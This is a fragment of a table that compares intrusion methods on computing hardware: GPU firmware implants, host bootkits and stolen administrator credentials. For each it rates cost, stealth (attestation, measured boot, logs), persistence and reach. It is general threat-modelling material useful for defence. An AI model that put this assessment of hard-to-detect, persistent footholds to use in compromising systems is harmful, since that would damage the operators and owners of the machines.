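| GPU firmware implant | Very high: a signing key or new flaw, plus code for the particular card | High on older cards; attestation should expose most implants on Hopper and later | Until someone rewrites the flash or discards the card | One card, and as much of its host as the IOMMU allows |
| Host bootkit | Moderate if a known flaw still works; high if it needs a new one | High once running; up-to-date revocations may block it and measured boot may reveal it | Until someone cleans the boot files, or the motherboard's firmware if the bootkit is there | The whole computer |
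| Stolen administrator credentials | Low: a deceptive email or a password stealer may be enough | Moderate: the login looks genuine but appears in logs | Until someone changes or revokes them, unless the intruder has added another way in | Every machine the account can open |
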